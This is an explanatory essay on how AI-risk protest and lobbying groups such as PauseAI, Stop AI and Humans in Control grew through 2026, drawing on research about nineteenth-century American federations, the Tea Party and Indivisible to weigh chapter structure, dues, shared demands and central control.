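# How AI-risk advocacy groups can grow while keeping clear demands, accurate claims and committed members

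## The groups, their growth and what growth puts at risk

AI-risk advocacy groups seek public or political action against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over AI systems and, in the worst case, human extinction. Some lobby legislators, some march, and a few blockade offices. Most want governments to stop companies from building systems more capable than people, either permanently or until someone can show that such systems are safe. The protest groups among them began in 2023 with a handful of volunteers. By the end of 2026 they had formed an international federation, staged a walkout across the United States and held a series of marches in London, and tens of thousands of people had signed up to one British campaign within days.

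The groups had hoped for growth on that scale, but it also strains them. People who join in a rush bring their own reasons, learn the arguments second-hand and may have nothing to do after the march.

### The groups in December 2026

PauseAI has the widest reach. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a binding international treaty to halt frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, worldwide until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI is a federation of partly self-governing local and national chapters that share a name, a purpose and some binding rules. Each recognized chapter has its own leaders and has duties to the central body, PauseAI Global, which coordinates the chapters under its chief executive, Maxime Fournes. A common charter limits how far any chapter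 may depart from the shared positions. In February 2026 PauseAI's *About Us* named leaders in thirteen countries, including Kenya, Serbia and Australia.

PauseAI US is legally separate from the PauseAI federation, despite the shared name. Its leader, Holly Elmore, is a former animal welfare activist, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. The two organizations ask for much the same pause, but the federation withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US in 2026. Readers debated the break under the forum post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

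Stop AI grew out of an earlier dispute over tactics. According to PauseAI, as quoted in Transformer, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to take illegal direct action, and PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. The two founded Stop AI in 2024. It wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, which it defines as any AI smarter than humans. Unlike a pause, this ban would stay in place even if such AI were proven safe. The group describes its method as non-violent civil resistance. In February 2025, three of its protesters were arrested after blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

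ControlAI buys advertising and lobbies legislators rather than organizing demonstrations. It is an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup run by Connor Leahy. According to its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, it formed in October 2023, just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It first targeted AI companies' "responsible scaling policies", the companies' own rules for when to build more powerful systems, which ControlAI saw as permission to carry on without limits. A copy of its campaigns page on Longterm Wiki shows that by March 2026 it had turned to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Transformer describes ControlAI's most notable achievement as a statement on extinction risk signed by members of both houses of the British parliament.

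Humans in Control is one of two American groups that started in 2026. Vael Gates founded it in January, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director in August. *Announcing Humans in Control* sets out three ground rules: AI should help people rather than replace them, companies and governments should answer for harm, and nobody should build AI that people cannot control. The group's long-term goal is a verifiable international agreement, and its nearer goal is to make AI safeguards matter in the 2028 presidential election. It uses a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams.

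Irreplaceable launched in August. Its founders are climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The group called the "Freeze AI" walkout of 20 October. The walkout's demand was a national freeze on AI development and greater public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 22 partner organizations, including Humans in Control.

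The two American groups show the difference between mobilizing and organizing. Mobilizing means getting people who already care to take an action, such as signing a petition or walking out of class. Organizing means developing people's skills, motives and relationships so that they can lead others. Irreplaceable mobilized people in about fifty places within three months of its launch. Humans in Control is trying to organize through its snowflake structure, and the first risk it lists is that in-person work will grow too slowly to matter by 2028.

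Britain's Pull the Plug makes a different kind of demand, about who should make decisions on AI. Its *About Us* page calls on the UK government to fund binding citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then decide, and to carry out their decisions. An assembly could in principle choose to continue AI development. A small team runs the campaign. It says that it is not anti-AI, and its complaints range from surveillance and misinformation to copyright and data centres.

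### From two protesters to a thousand

PauseAI's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its first protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, was even smaller. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) quotes Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, as saying that a fellow campaigner organized it and nobody turned up except Miller. That October, PauseAI and its collaborators announced simultaneous protests in seven places across six countries, and the forum post *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* advertised them to possible recruits. Protests followed at the Bletchley summit in November and at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in February 2024. In May 2024, before the follow-up summit in Seoul, PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries.

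The groups spread to new places faster than their protests grew. *One year of PauseAI UK*, an organizer's progress report, says that when the year began, the British group's largest protest had drawn fewer than fifty people. In June 2025 the federation held its biggest protest until then, again outside DeepMind, and the first PauseCon, a training event for volunteers. A joint march through London on 28 February 2026 drew more than 300 people, according to PauseAI (2026), one of the organizers. *One year of PauseAI UK* put the doubling time of protest attendance at about seven months.

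In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The news was also full of AI agents that had hacked into companies. On 18 September Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in recent days. The American walkout followed in October. On 21 November PauseAI held what it called its largest rally to date. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts the crowd at around 1,000. Two weeks later Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people to Downing Street.

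The November figure is poorly supported. Mills mentions it in passing, in an article about the December march for a specialist news site, and gives no source, so it may well be PauseAI's own estimate. The growth it implies is also less dramatic than it looks, because a crowd of 300 in late February that doubled every seven months would have reached about 700 by late November. The campaign's list gained tens of thousands of names in September, but attendance seems to have risen only somewhat above its earlier trend. The comparison is rough, since several organizations brought people to the February march, but it hints that a campaign's list can grow much more than its attendance.

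### What the figures count

Sign-ups, protest turnout, paying members and volunteer organisers are four different measures of a group's size. Sign-ups are the easiest to get and the hardest to check. Only PauseAI UK can know how many people signed up with it in September, and Foot does not say where "tens of thousands" comes from. PauseAI's leaders said in mid-2026, before the surge, that about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer across the federation. Applying to volunteer is a stronger sign of commitment than signing up, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do the work.

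Outsiders can count attendees, and the counts they made in October were modest. KQED found about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. If those two sites were typical of the fifty or so, which they may not have been, the national total was in the low thousands at most.

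Figures for dues-paying members are scarce. PauseAI's leaders say their French chapter, which they call their first self-sustaining one, has more than a hundred. The closest figure for active organizers is PauseAI's count of about eighty people from fifteen countries at a training conference in Brussels in the first half of 2026. Attendance doesn't show how many of them went on to lead anything, though PauseAI says that some soon founded a Belgian chapter. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* gives an example of this level of commitment in Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at Leicester who put a degree on hold to leaflet, run media campaigns and give public talks as a PauseAI volunteer, and who helped organize the emergency protest after Coxon's resignation.

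The numbers fall steeply, from tens of thousands of names to about a thousand people at a rally to perhaps a hundred who pay or have trained. These figures come from different countries and months, so they don't give a conversion rate. They do suggest that a group could double its list without changing its depth, meaning how far its members understand the issue, hold responsibility and stay active. In its announcement, Humans in Control treats people's willingness to take part as the easy thing to show, and says it is too early to judge whether volunteers will stay, take real responsibility and build teams that run without close staff direction.

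### What a growing group can lose

As a group grows, its members can stop asking for the same thing, and its speakers can start claiming more than the technical evidence supports. The group can also lose committed members, or never gain them, so that a few people do the work even as the membership list gets longer. An invented case shows how each of these problems can develop while membership rises.

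Suppose twenty people in a mid-sized town want a halt to training the most powerful AI systems until an independent body can verify that the systems are safe. They have read enough to defend the idea. A resignation at an AI company makes the news, and within two months the group has 400 names on its list and 150 people at its rally.

Sixty of the newcomers came because a developer wants to build a data centre by the river, and forty because image generators have taken their illustration work. These are fair reasons to be at a rally about AI. But when the town's member of parliament asks what the crowd wants, three people give different answers, and the politician picks the easiest one to grant, a review of the data centre's water permit. The crowd is seven times the size of the founding group, but the politician is no closer to supporting a halt.

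The founders wrote in their leaflet that some AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI above ten per cent. A new volunteer shortens this to "scientists say AI will kill us all by 2030". This version spreads much better and brings in another hundred names. Then a local reporter rings one of the scientists, learns that the scientist never said it, and starts to doubt the group's true claims too.

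This can happen without anyone being dishonest. In a September post that Irreplaceable reproduces, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone above ten per cent "within the next decade". Ten days later Foot wrote of warnings of a ten per cent chance "by the end of the decade". The two phrases may come from different statements, but the first period ends in 2036 and the second in about 2030, and few people at a rally would notice the difference.

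In the town, the same six people still book the hall, answer the email and print the placards. The newcomers come to a rally and then hear nothing until the next one. By spring the mailing list has 600 names, but only 25 people come to meetings. When two of the six move away, nobody who remains knows how to send a message to the list.

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. If the founders insist on a single slogan, the sixty people worried about the river may leave. If they keep newcomers by giving them responsibility, those newcomers will also speak for the group and influence what it claims. Twenty people can resolve these conflicts by talking, but a federation with chapters in a dozen countries needs rules and training, and a surge like September's leaves little time to set them up.

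### Should there be a mass movement at all?

The argument for one starts from public opinion. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk*, notes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already believe that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue is not yet extremely important to them. Politicians fear blame for a disaster, especially one they were warned about, so stronger public feeling ought to move them. Wiblin adds that a determined American government could easily stop the race to superintelligent AI, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it, and the machines they need come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations.

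PauseAI's leaders reach the same conclusion from their lobbying. They report that a member of the European Parliament agreed with them but asked for more public support. Fournes even calls the pause instrumental. In Fournes's view, the main goal is a large body of citizens who understand catastrophic risk and would back a range of good policies, and the pause is the one clear demand they need to unite around.

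Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, have long been sceptical. They think a pause is very unlikely and worry that street protests make people doing patient policy work look unserious. They also expect a coalition with artists, environmentalists and copyright lobbyists to end up fighting image generators, which have little to do with extinction risk.

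That last point leads to the main doubt about building a mass movement, which is that it will not stay what its founders intended. Its demands may gradually shift from catastrophic risk to whatever angers people most. AI safety may become a partisan issue, with one party supporting it and the other attacking it. Or the movement may turn against AI as such. There are traces of all three. One sign KQED saw outside OpenAI's office read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Humans in Control calls itself cross-partisan, yet it joined a walkout alongside the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, both groups of the American left. PauseAI objected in November 2025 when Transformer grouped it under the label "anti-AI", and Transformer then clarified that not all the groups in its guide oppose all forms of AI.

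Some evidence also points away from polarization. PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Signing the same declaration takes much less commitment than campaigning together, but this range of endorsers shows that the issue had not yet split along party lines in the spring of 2026.

PauseAI's leaders reply more generally that worry about AI is rising whether or not anybody organizes it, and that without a disciplined movement it will find a more diffuse or more hostile outlet. The first claim is hard to dispute. Activism against data centres was already escalating sharply in the second quarter of 2025, environmental worries drove much of it, and Irreplaceable found its 22 partners within three months.

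It is much less clear that an AI-risk group can steer the concern once it exists. In a coalition with nurses, climate campaigners and student networks, a small group with an unfamiliar demand may be the one that compromises. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on the February march in London, describes the marchers' mixed motives as both a challenge and an opportunity, and quotes Fournes telling the crowd that people with very different worries had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". PauseAI also says that marchers who came because of present-day harms took up the demand for a pause on their own at the assembly afterwards, but the only evidence for this is the organizers' account. Humans in Control says its own plan could fail if people care about today's harms but don't want to organize around loss of control. Its training programs try to connect the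 two, but it has not yet reported whether they succeed.

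## How associations built on local chapters grew and held together

Like the AI-risk groups, but on a larger scale, American associations of the nineteenth century had to keep scattered strangers committed to a common purpose and active after the first excitement had passed. Many managed this for decades. They campaigned against alcohol, organized farmers, insured working men and pressed for women's right to vote, and the biggest enrolled hundreds of thousands or even millions of people.

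### What the classic associations had in common

*A Nation of Organizers* (Skocpol, Ganz and Munson, 2000) tested against the records the popular belief that these groups were small and spontaneous, formed by neighbours who had little to do with government or with other towns. The political scientist Robert Putnam had even left local branches of national organizations out of a count of Italian civic groups, arguing that groups set up from outside tend to fail.

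No complete list of past associations exists, so the researchers could not draw a random sample. They began with the largest, searching directories and histories for every voluntary group, apart from churches and political parties, that had ever enrolled at least one per cent of American adults (or of men or women, if the group admitted only one sex). They found 58 and analysed the 46 that had reached that size before the 1940s. These included the Odd Fellows (a mutual-aid brotherhood), the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, the parent-teacher association and the Ku Klux Klan.

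Thirty-four of the 46 associations became federations with local, state and national tiers and elected representatives at each. Only six settled permanently on a national centre and local branches with no tier between them. In 28 cases the founders meant to cover the whole country from the start, and only six associations grew out of a merger of existing groups.

Skocpol and colleagues used city directories, which listed the groups active in a town, to check whether the largest federations were typical. In 26 cities around 1910, an average of 78 per cent of listed groups, counting churches and unions, belonged to some wider body. They also traced named groups in eight small cities through directories published roughly every ten years from 1890 to 1920, and called a group stable if it appeared in three directories in a row or in the last two. Among chapters of the largest federations, 60 per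 cent were stable, compared with 19 per cent of unattached local groups.

The comparison favours the giant federations because the study included them for having grown so large, which they were unlikely to do if their chapters kept dying. Among smaller federations, which were not chosen for their growth, only 30 per cent of chapters survived, and in two of the eight cities their chapters did worse than unattached groups. Belonging to a federation probably helped a chapter survive, but part of the gap must come from belonging to a successful one.

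### Copying the government

Skocpol and colleagues think these very different bodies adopted the same three tiers because they copied the government of the United States. Part of the attraction was that laws came from town, state and national authorities, so a group that wanted to change them needed people at every level. In 1881 the head of the Good Templars, a temperance order, justified its structure by arguing that the liquor trade had local, state and national organizations, so its opponents needed them too.

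Leverage can't explain why lodges with no political aims did the same. Skocpol and colleagues explain this by imitation. People who have to build something difficult in uncertain conditions tend to copy a model that others already understand and respect. The Odd Fellows had come from England, where committees of notables ran the order. In the 1820s the Baltimore members created separate local, state and national lodges, and their leader toured other states, offering lodges the chance to send representatives to a national body without becoming subordinate to Maryland. The constitution they wrote echoed the preamble to the U.S. Constitution, including its blessings for "ourselves and posterity".

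The best structure for a group outside the United States depends on which explanation is right. If the tiers worked because they matched the levels at which governments made decisions, then a group that seeks an international treaty needs national chapters strong enough to press each government. If they worked because Americans already knew how to run them, a foreign group would do better to adopt a form its own members know.

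The middle tier of state organizations also came early. Skocpol and colleagues had dates for 30 of the federations. Eleven had organizations in at least 60 per cent of the states before they had enrolled one per cent of adults, about half reached the two marks at around the same time, and only three clearly reached the membership mark first. The researchers read this as strong evidence that state bodies helped recruitment. The order of events alone doesn't establish that, since an association that could find willing organizers in thirty states might have grown whatever its structure. But it does rule out the idea that state offices were generally added only after the members had arrived.

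### The working parts of a federation

To use the name, a local group had to apply to a higher body for a charter, and applying brought it help. In 1869 a railway car builder named David Royal moved from Delaware to Minneapolis and promoted the Knights of Pythias, a brotherhood founded five years earlier, until thirteen workmates had signed a list. Royal wrote to the order's national head, Samuel Read, who sent blank forms and full instructions. When a second member arrived from Indianapolis and wrote in separately, Read put the two in touch, and in July 1870 he came in person to help organize the lodge. The charter system gave Minneapolis one lodge under the common rules, when two rival lodges might have formed. It also let the two newcomers found the lodge themselves, and they became its first president and secretary when it applied for its charter.

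Every chapter shared a written constitution and ritual, so members who moved could take a "traveling card" to a lodge in another town and find the meeting familiar. Anyone who had attended enough meetings also knew how to start a chapter. With this shared routine, a chapter could succeed even if its founders left. Seven men passing through St Louis in 1834 petitioned for the first Odd Fellows lodge in the western Mississippi valley. By the time it opened, all but one of them had gone and others had taken their places, yet after a year it had 115 members.

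Chapters elected delegates to state conventions, and state bodies sent representatives to national ones. This gave members a say in the decisions that bound them, and gave people who lost an argument a reason to stay and try again. Members could also press national leaders for changes. New York clubwomen had created the General Federation of Women's Clubs without state units, but women in Maine and Utah formed their own and pressed the national body to accept them, which it did. Skocpol and colleagues note that, despite these elections, many federations broke apart in internal battles.

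Dues tied the local, state and national levels together. Members paid small sums to their chapter, which passed a share upward to support elected officers and organizing work. National leaders therefore needed members, and state leaders, who kept part of the money, had a reason to found chapters. In a recession the higher levels might forgive some of what a chapter owed, and if a chapter's hall burned down, they asked the other chapters for help.

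Much of the money went on travel. Frances Willard of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union travelled constantly by train, founding local groups and encouraging the state leaders who would look after them. Such visits spread a common message more reliably than pamphlets, because the visitor could correct misunderstandings on the spot. National leaders also learned from the visits which chapters were in trouble. The Fraternal Order of Eagles had a "Big Brother" scheme in which healthy chapters helped failing neighbours.

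Last, the federations gave many members an office to hold and higher ones to rise to. Skocpol (2004) estimates in *Voice and Inequality* that the biggest federations had 15,000 to 17,000 chapters, each needing 12 to 18 officers and committee leaders every year. At the midpoints of those ranges, that is about 240,000 posts in a single organization. In 1955, the twenty largest federations gave leadership roles to three to five per cent of American adults. Having a job to do gave these members an added reason to turn up. They learned to run a meeting, keep accounts and speak in debate, and an ambitious one could rise from the local lodge to state and national office.

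Skocpol and colleagues rely on convention reports and members' memoirs, and they don't compare federations that had rituals or ladders with otherwise similar ones that lacked them, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of any one part. The best evidence for combining the parts comes from the temperance movement, where organizations with the same cause tried different structures within a few decades. The American Temperance Society was too top-down to keep its popular appeal and became a centre for publishing and lobbying. The Washingtonians of the 1840s had loosely connected local groups, few rules and no state or national governing body. They drew huge numbers of people but could not sustain themselves once the fervour passed. Many temperance supporters then moved to the Sons of Temperance and the Good Templars, two lasting organizations that combined moral passion with lodges, ritual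 and elected tiers.

### From members to managers

This kind of association declined steeply after the mid-1960s. Skocpol's book *Diminished Democracy* (2003) describes a shift "from membership to management", and the 2004 address summarizes the argument. The number of national associations rose from about 6,000 in 1960 to about 23,000 in 1990, but many of the new ones had no chapters, and some had no members. Professional staff ran them from offices in Washington or New York and spoke on behalf of supporters who had never met.

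Skocpol gives several causes. The Vietnam War broke the habit of men from different classes joining the same organizations. Younger Americans turned away from lodges that excluded black people and separated the sexes. The federal government took on new responsibilities, which gave lawyers and lobbyists more to do. Foundation grants and computerized mailing lists brought in money faster than dues did. In a short version of the argument in The American Prospect, Skocpol writes that leaders funded this way have "no need to share leadership and organizational control" with their chapters.

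Other scholars dispute both the cause of the decline and the harm it did. Some attribute it to gradual changes in how millions of ordinary people chose to spend their time. Skocpol accepts that as part of the explanation but thinks well-educated people led a sudden exit. She points to the Massachusetts state senate, whose forty members have listed their affiliations since 1920. Until 1960 at least four-fifths of them claimed ties to cross-class fellowship groups, and after 1965 they largely stopped, sooner than other men in the state. This is decent evidence that one state's elite left early, but it can't show whether everyone else followed their example or left for their own reasons.

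More optimistic writers reply that advocacy groups won rights for people the old lodges had shut out, and that Americans now find fellowship in smaller, more flexible ways. Skocpol concedes much of this, but her main objection is that the gains in influence went to the educated and well-off.

Skocpol points out exceptions to the trend: the National Rifle Association, the National Right to Life Committee and the Christian Coalition all flourished as chapter-based federations after the supposed turn to management. The sociologist John McCarthy, whose work Skocpol cites, compared the two sides of the American abortion debate. He found that the anti-abortion side, which could build on churches and existing networks, had more influence with less public support than opponents who relied on direct mail. So groups could still organize through local chapters, at least where they had something like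 a church network to build on.

### Groups that multiplied within months

Two recent American movements grew at a pace much closer to that of the AI-risk groups. The Tea Party, a conservative revolt against President Barack Obama, began in February 2009. The anti-Trump "Resistance" began within days of the November 2016 election. In *The Tea Party and the Resistance*, Skocpol and Tervo counted local groups in both movements. They worked mainly from the online lists of two national bodies, Tea Party Patriots and Indivisible, and removed errors and duplicates. They found about 175 Tea Party groups by August 2009, about 750 by late autumn and more than 1,600 within a year. The Resistance grew faster, with 1,500 to 2,000 groups across all fifty states by February 2017, three months after the election.

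In *Resist, Persist, and Transform*, Gose and Skocpol (2019) followed ten such groups in eight counties that had voted for Trump, all outside big cities, and sent questionnaires to leaders and members there and across Pennsylvania. Teams of two to five people, mostly women, founded the groups. Many of the founders first met through Pantsuit Nation, a Facebook group for Hillary Clinton's supporters, or on the buses to the Women's March of January 2017. All ten groups had held a founding meeting by the end of February.

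Indivisible began in December 2016 as an online guide by former congressional staff on how to put pressure on a member of Congress. Nobody chartered the ten groups, which were already running by the time Indivisible became a formal organization in March 2017. Gose and Skocpol conclude that the free guide may have mattered more to the spread of local groups than anything the staffed organization did later. The guide resembles the blank forms and instructions that Samuel Read posted to Minneapolis, except that people who used it had no obligation to its writers afterwards.

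The national bodies attached themselves to this growth and sometimes overstated their part in it. Indivisible claimed close to 6,000 "chapters" by late 2017. Skocpol and Tervo call that a considerable exaggeration, since only about half the entries on its map were groups and many real groups never affiliated with Indivisible. Lara Putnam and Skocpol, writing in Democracy in 2018, also thought that big-city advocates sometimes overestimated their own importance in coordinating local activists. Rafail and McCarthy, in *The Rise, Fall, and Influence of the Tea Party Insurgency*, use the word "chapter" for local Tea Party groups but warn that it doesn't imply a strong or stable tie to an umbrella organization. An AI-risk group's map of chapters could likewise overstate how many local groups exist and how closely they are tied to the national body.

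Money did little to strengthen the ties between Indivisible's national organization and its local groups. Donors gave Indivisible nearly $40 million between 2017 and 2019, and it spent most of this on professional staff, who numbered between 75 and 100 by 2019. According to Skocpol and Tervo, only "small dribbles" reached local groups, which relied on volunteers and small donations. Of the 84 groups whose leaders answered Gose and Skocpol's Pennsylvania survey in early 2019, only two had introduced regular dues.

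The centre also could not commit the local groups to a position. Indivisible's members could all unite to defend Obama's health-care law in 2017, as Tea Party members had united against it in 2009. But when Indivisible urged its groups to endorse candidates in Democratic primaries, only dozens took part, because local leaders feared splitting their members. Indivisible also canvassed its email list about the presidential race, but the result could not bind local groups as a vote of delegates can. In the Tea Party, the national sponsors and local members were further apart. *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (Williamson, Skocpol and Coggin, 2011) describes the movement as a new identity for conservative activists that Republican business elites paid for. The sponsors wanted lower taxes and weaker regulation, while many local members cared most about immigration and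 Christian family values, and the Republican Party eventually moved towards the members.

### How long the new groups lasted

Most of the Resistance groups that Gose and Skocpol followed were still active after two years. Their survival did not depend on maintaining ties to a national or regional network, which counts against the federation model. The groups that lasted divided the work among small teams and were good at replacing leaders who burned out. Only one leader in the 2019 survey reported that an original group had closed, though people whose groups have closed are less likely to answer a survey. Of the 36 Pennsylvania groups whose leaders filled in the 2017 questionnaire, 15 answered again, and the survey doesn't show what happened to the other 21.

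The Tea Party's longer record is much bleaker. *Threat, Political Integration, and the Disappearance of Local Tea Party Groups* (2023), a chapter of Rafail and McCarthy's book, tracked 3,587 local groups using web crawlers and newspaper reports. More than 2,000 were active in 2011 and 2012, but by the end of 2014 fewer than one in ten showed any sign of activity. Protest had faded even earlier. It peaked at more than a million people on a single day in April 2010 and never reached that level again, according to *The Trajectory of the Tea Party Insurgency* (Rafail and McCarthy, 2023).

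Skocpol, who co-wrote most of the research on both the old federations and the new groups, disagrees with Rafail and McCarthy about what this decline means. In a review of *The Rise, Fall, and Influence of the Tea Party Insurgency* (2024), Skocpol reports from fieldwork that some groups kept meeting between 2016 and 2020. Skocpol's larger objection is that Rafail and McCarthy mistake loose organization for weakness. Skocpol argues that thousands of independent groups could influence local voters and frighten Republican politicians in every district. On this view, many groups stopped meeting because their allies had taken over the party, which makes their disappearance a sign of success.

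Rafail and McCarthy also found that the election of Tea Party politicians had little effect on whether local groups survived. Although the Tea Party did change the Republican Party, this finding makes it less likely that the groups disbanded because they had won. Rafail and McCarthy instead link the decline to the economic recovery. Skocpol doubts that economic hardship drove the movement in the first place, and criticizes their statistics for apparently ignoring differences in population between counties, so the cause remains unsettled. The scale of the decline is clearer. Some groups may have met without leaving a trace online, but even a generous allowance for them would leave most groups gone within six years.

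This figure is not comparable with the 60 per cent of old federation chapters that lasted, so the gap between them does not show that the classic model worked better. A lodge that opened in 1902 and closed in 1908 would appear in neither the 1900 nor the 1910 directory, so the older count misses many failures that a web crawler would catch.

### What an AI-risk group can borrow

The charter and the starter kit carry over best to AI-risk groups because they work quickly. The Indivisible guide spread within weeks, and the Knights of Pythias did something similar by post. But Indivisible asked for almost nothing in return and could not steer what followed. A group facing a surge like that of September 2026 can give newcomers a tested way to begin. Before they use its name, it can ask them for something in return, such as a commitment to the shared demand.

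The middle tier of state and regional organizations is harder to set up quickly. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union had organizations in 60 per cent of states and territories by the early 1880s but did not enrol one per cent of American women until the late 1910s. AI-risk groups don't expect to have thirty years, but they can recruit regional leaders before the next wave of publicity instead of after it. Most of the large federations followed that order or came close to it.

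AI also changes much faster than drinking and saloons did. A temperance order could settle its purpose at one convention and keep it until the next, a year or two later. Delegates to an AI-risk federation could vote on its central demand at that pace, but a smaller body that had the members' trust would have to decide how to respond to a newly released model.

The old federations offered sociability, recreation and often insurance, so people joined for a mix of reasons and took up the politics later. A group focused on human extinction has fewer such attractions. But Gose and Skocpol found that members of the anti-Trump groups often said they stayed on through exhaustion for the sake of friends they had made there. Regular meetings seem to provide some of the fellowship that the lodges did, though when one friend drops out, the other may follow.

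Skocpol's defence of loose networks doesn't apply well to AI-risk groups. The Tea Party and the Resistance each had a party to take over or support and an election every two years, and a local group could help by backing whichever candidate suited its district. Groups that want both parties to support one treaty can't let each chapter choose its own version of the goal. They need more of the old federations' binding rules, though this comparison doesn't show how many more.

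How long the work will take also matters. Humans in Control wants to influence the 2028 presidential election, and loosely tied volunteer groups have twice stayed active for about as long as that would take. Governments would need years to negotiate an AI treaty, and someone would have to keep pressing them to obey it.

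## How much freedom chapters should have

A federation can require every chapter to support the same treaty without settling who decides whether to block a road, answer a reporter or join another group's march. That question is hardest to settle during a surge, when new chapters form faster than anyone at the centre can get to know them.

### What each arrangement costs, and who pays

A chapter that doesn't need permission can act on the day news breaks. Its members are also likely to know their town better than a distant office does. *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005), a review of research on nonviolent protest, shows what insiders add to strategy with an example from the United Farm Workers' campaign for a contract with grape growers. Mexican and Mexican-American leaders held a crucial meeting on 16 September, Mexican Independence Day, in Our Lady of Guadalupe Church in Delano, California, the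 community's religious centre. People also tend to work harder for a plan they made themselves, which matters to a group that can't pay them.

A chapter that takes a risky action also puts the other chapters at risk. Suppose a chapter in Bristol blocks the road to a data centre and holds up an ambulance. Reporters will name the federation, since few of them know or care which chapter did it. A member of parliament in Leeds then cancels a meeting with the local chapter, which had spent a year building that relationship and had no say in the blockade.

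The drawbacks of central control fall on the chapters' volunteers. If a central office writes the message, every chapter asks for the same thing, but a chapter whose neighbours worry about their jobs has to talk about extinction, and people walk past its stall. If the office decides for all chapters, it can respond to a new AI model within a day, but volunteers learn from a press release what they are now campaigning for. The office can also withdraw a false claim or call off a reckless protest. But when the office is wrong, every chapter repeats the mistake, and none of them has tried an alternative that might expose it.

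Leaders sometimes misjudge what people on the spot can achieve. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, Martin Luther King and other civil rights leaders were debating whether to let children join demonstrations meant to fill the city's jails. While King was away at a speaking engagement, the other leaders began including children, and he accepted the decision when he returned. The campaign succeeded, and Fuller thinks it might have failed if King alone had planned it. But the decision could also have left children badly hurt and discredited the movement, and King would have been held responsible.

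Speed counts on both sides. Fifty free chapters can each start something by the weekend, but they may need months to agree to stop.

### Gamson's fifty-three groups

William Gamson made the best-known attempt to test whether central control helps groups succeed. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), Gamson drew 53 "challenging groups", many of them trade unions, at random from the hundreds active in the United States between 1800 and 1945. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) describes the two measures of success Gamson used. The first was acceptance, which meant that opponents came to treat the group as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. The second was new advantages, which meant that the people the group spoke for gained something during the campaign or soon after. Of the 53 groups, 49 per cent won new advantages.

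Gamson counted a group as bureaucratic if it had a written constitution or charter, kept a list of its members and had at least three levels, such as national officers, chapter heads and ordinary members. It was centralized if one leader or committee held the effective power, and factional if it went through a formal split. A group can be bureaucratic without being centralized, as when a federation has many written rules and tiers but still leaves its chapters a good deal of power.

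*Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reports that successful groups tended to be more bureaucratic and more centralized, and to have fewer splits. Groups with a single demand also did better than groups with several. Taken at face value, these findings support having strong central leadership and one clear demand.

But the sample is only 53 groups. If about half were centralized, reclassifying four of those from success to failure would lower the success rate for centralized groups by about fifteen percentage points. Gamson also compared the groups one feature at a time, which can't separate the effect of centralization from the effects of other features centralized groups shared. Giugni also lists the objections that one group's success may have depended on another's, that outside events may have decided the result, and that the many unions in the sample may not resemble other kinds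 of protest groups.

Because Gamson printed the full data, others could test these doubts. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, compared many features and found that the most important was whether a group tried to replace its opponent, which usually led to failure. The next most important were the number of its allies, the absence of factionalism, specific and limited goals, and willingness to use sanctions against opponents. Centralization was not on the list. A 1992 reanalysis by Frey and colleagues also concluded that groups should avoid factionalism and trying to replace an opponent. Mirowsky and Ross (1981) found that factors under a group's control mattered more than outside support or circumstances. Organization contributed to success, but beliefs and goals contributed more.

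In the most damaging reanalysis, Jack Goldstone found in 1980 that organization and tactics had no effect on whether groups succeeded, and that the timing of success followed broad national crises. The dispute that followed was largely about method and was never clearly settled. If Goldstone is right, a group's structure matters less for winning than for keeping the group together until a crisis comes, with members who know what to ask for.

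The finding about splits has held up better than the finding about central control, but the two may be connected, because central control may help a group indirectly by preventing splits. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* notes that Gamson's centralized groups were the best at preventing them. Case studies suggest the same. Students for a Democratic Society, a large American anti-war organization of the 1960s, encouraged broad participation in decisions, but as membership grew it had no good way to manage disagreement about its direction. The Clamshell Alliance, which opposed nuclear power, fell apart for a similar reason.

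Failure may also cause the quarrels. Members of a losing group have more to argue about and less reason to stay, and Kretschmer warns that splits and decline can both have some other cause. Gerlach (1971) doubts that central command deserves its reputation, calling the belief that a pyramid of authority is the efficient and mature way to organize a "powerful bias".

The sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward went further and argued that movements do better when they avoid building strong organizations. In their account, poor people win through disruption, by withholding the work, rent or obedience that institutions depend on. Their argument applies poorly to most AI-risk groups, whose members have little that an AI company needs. Researchers inside the companies are an exception, but they can resign, as Jacob Coxon did, without a chapter.

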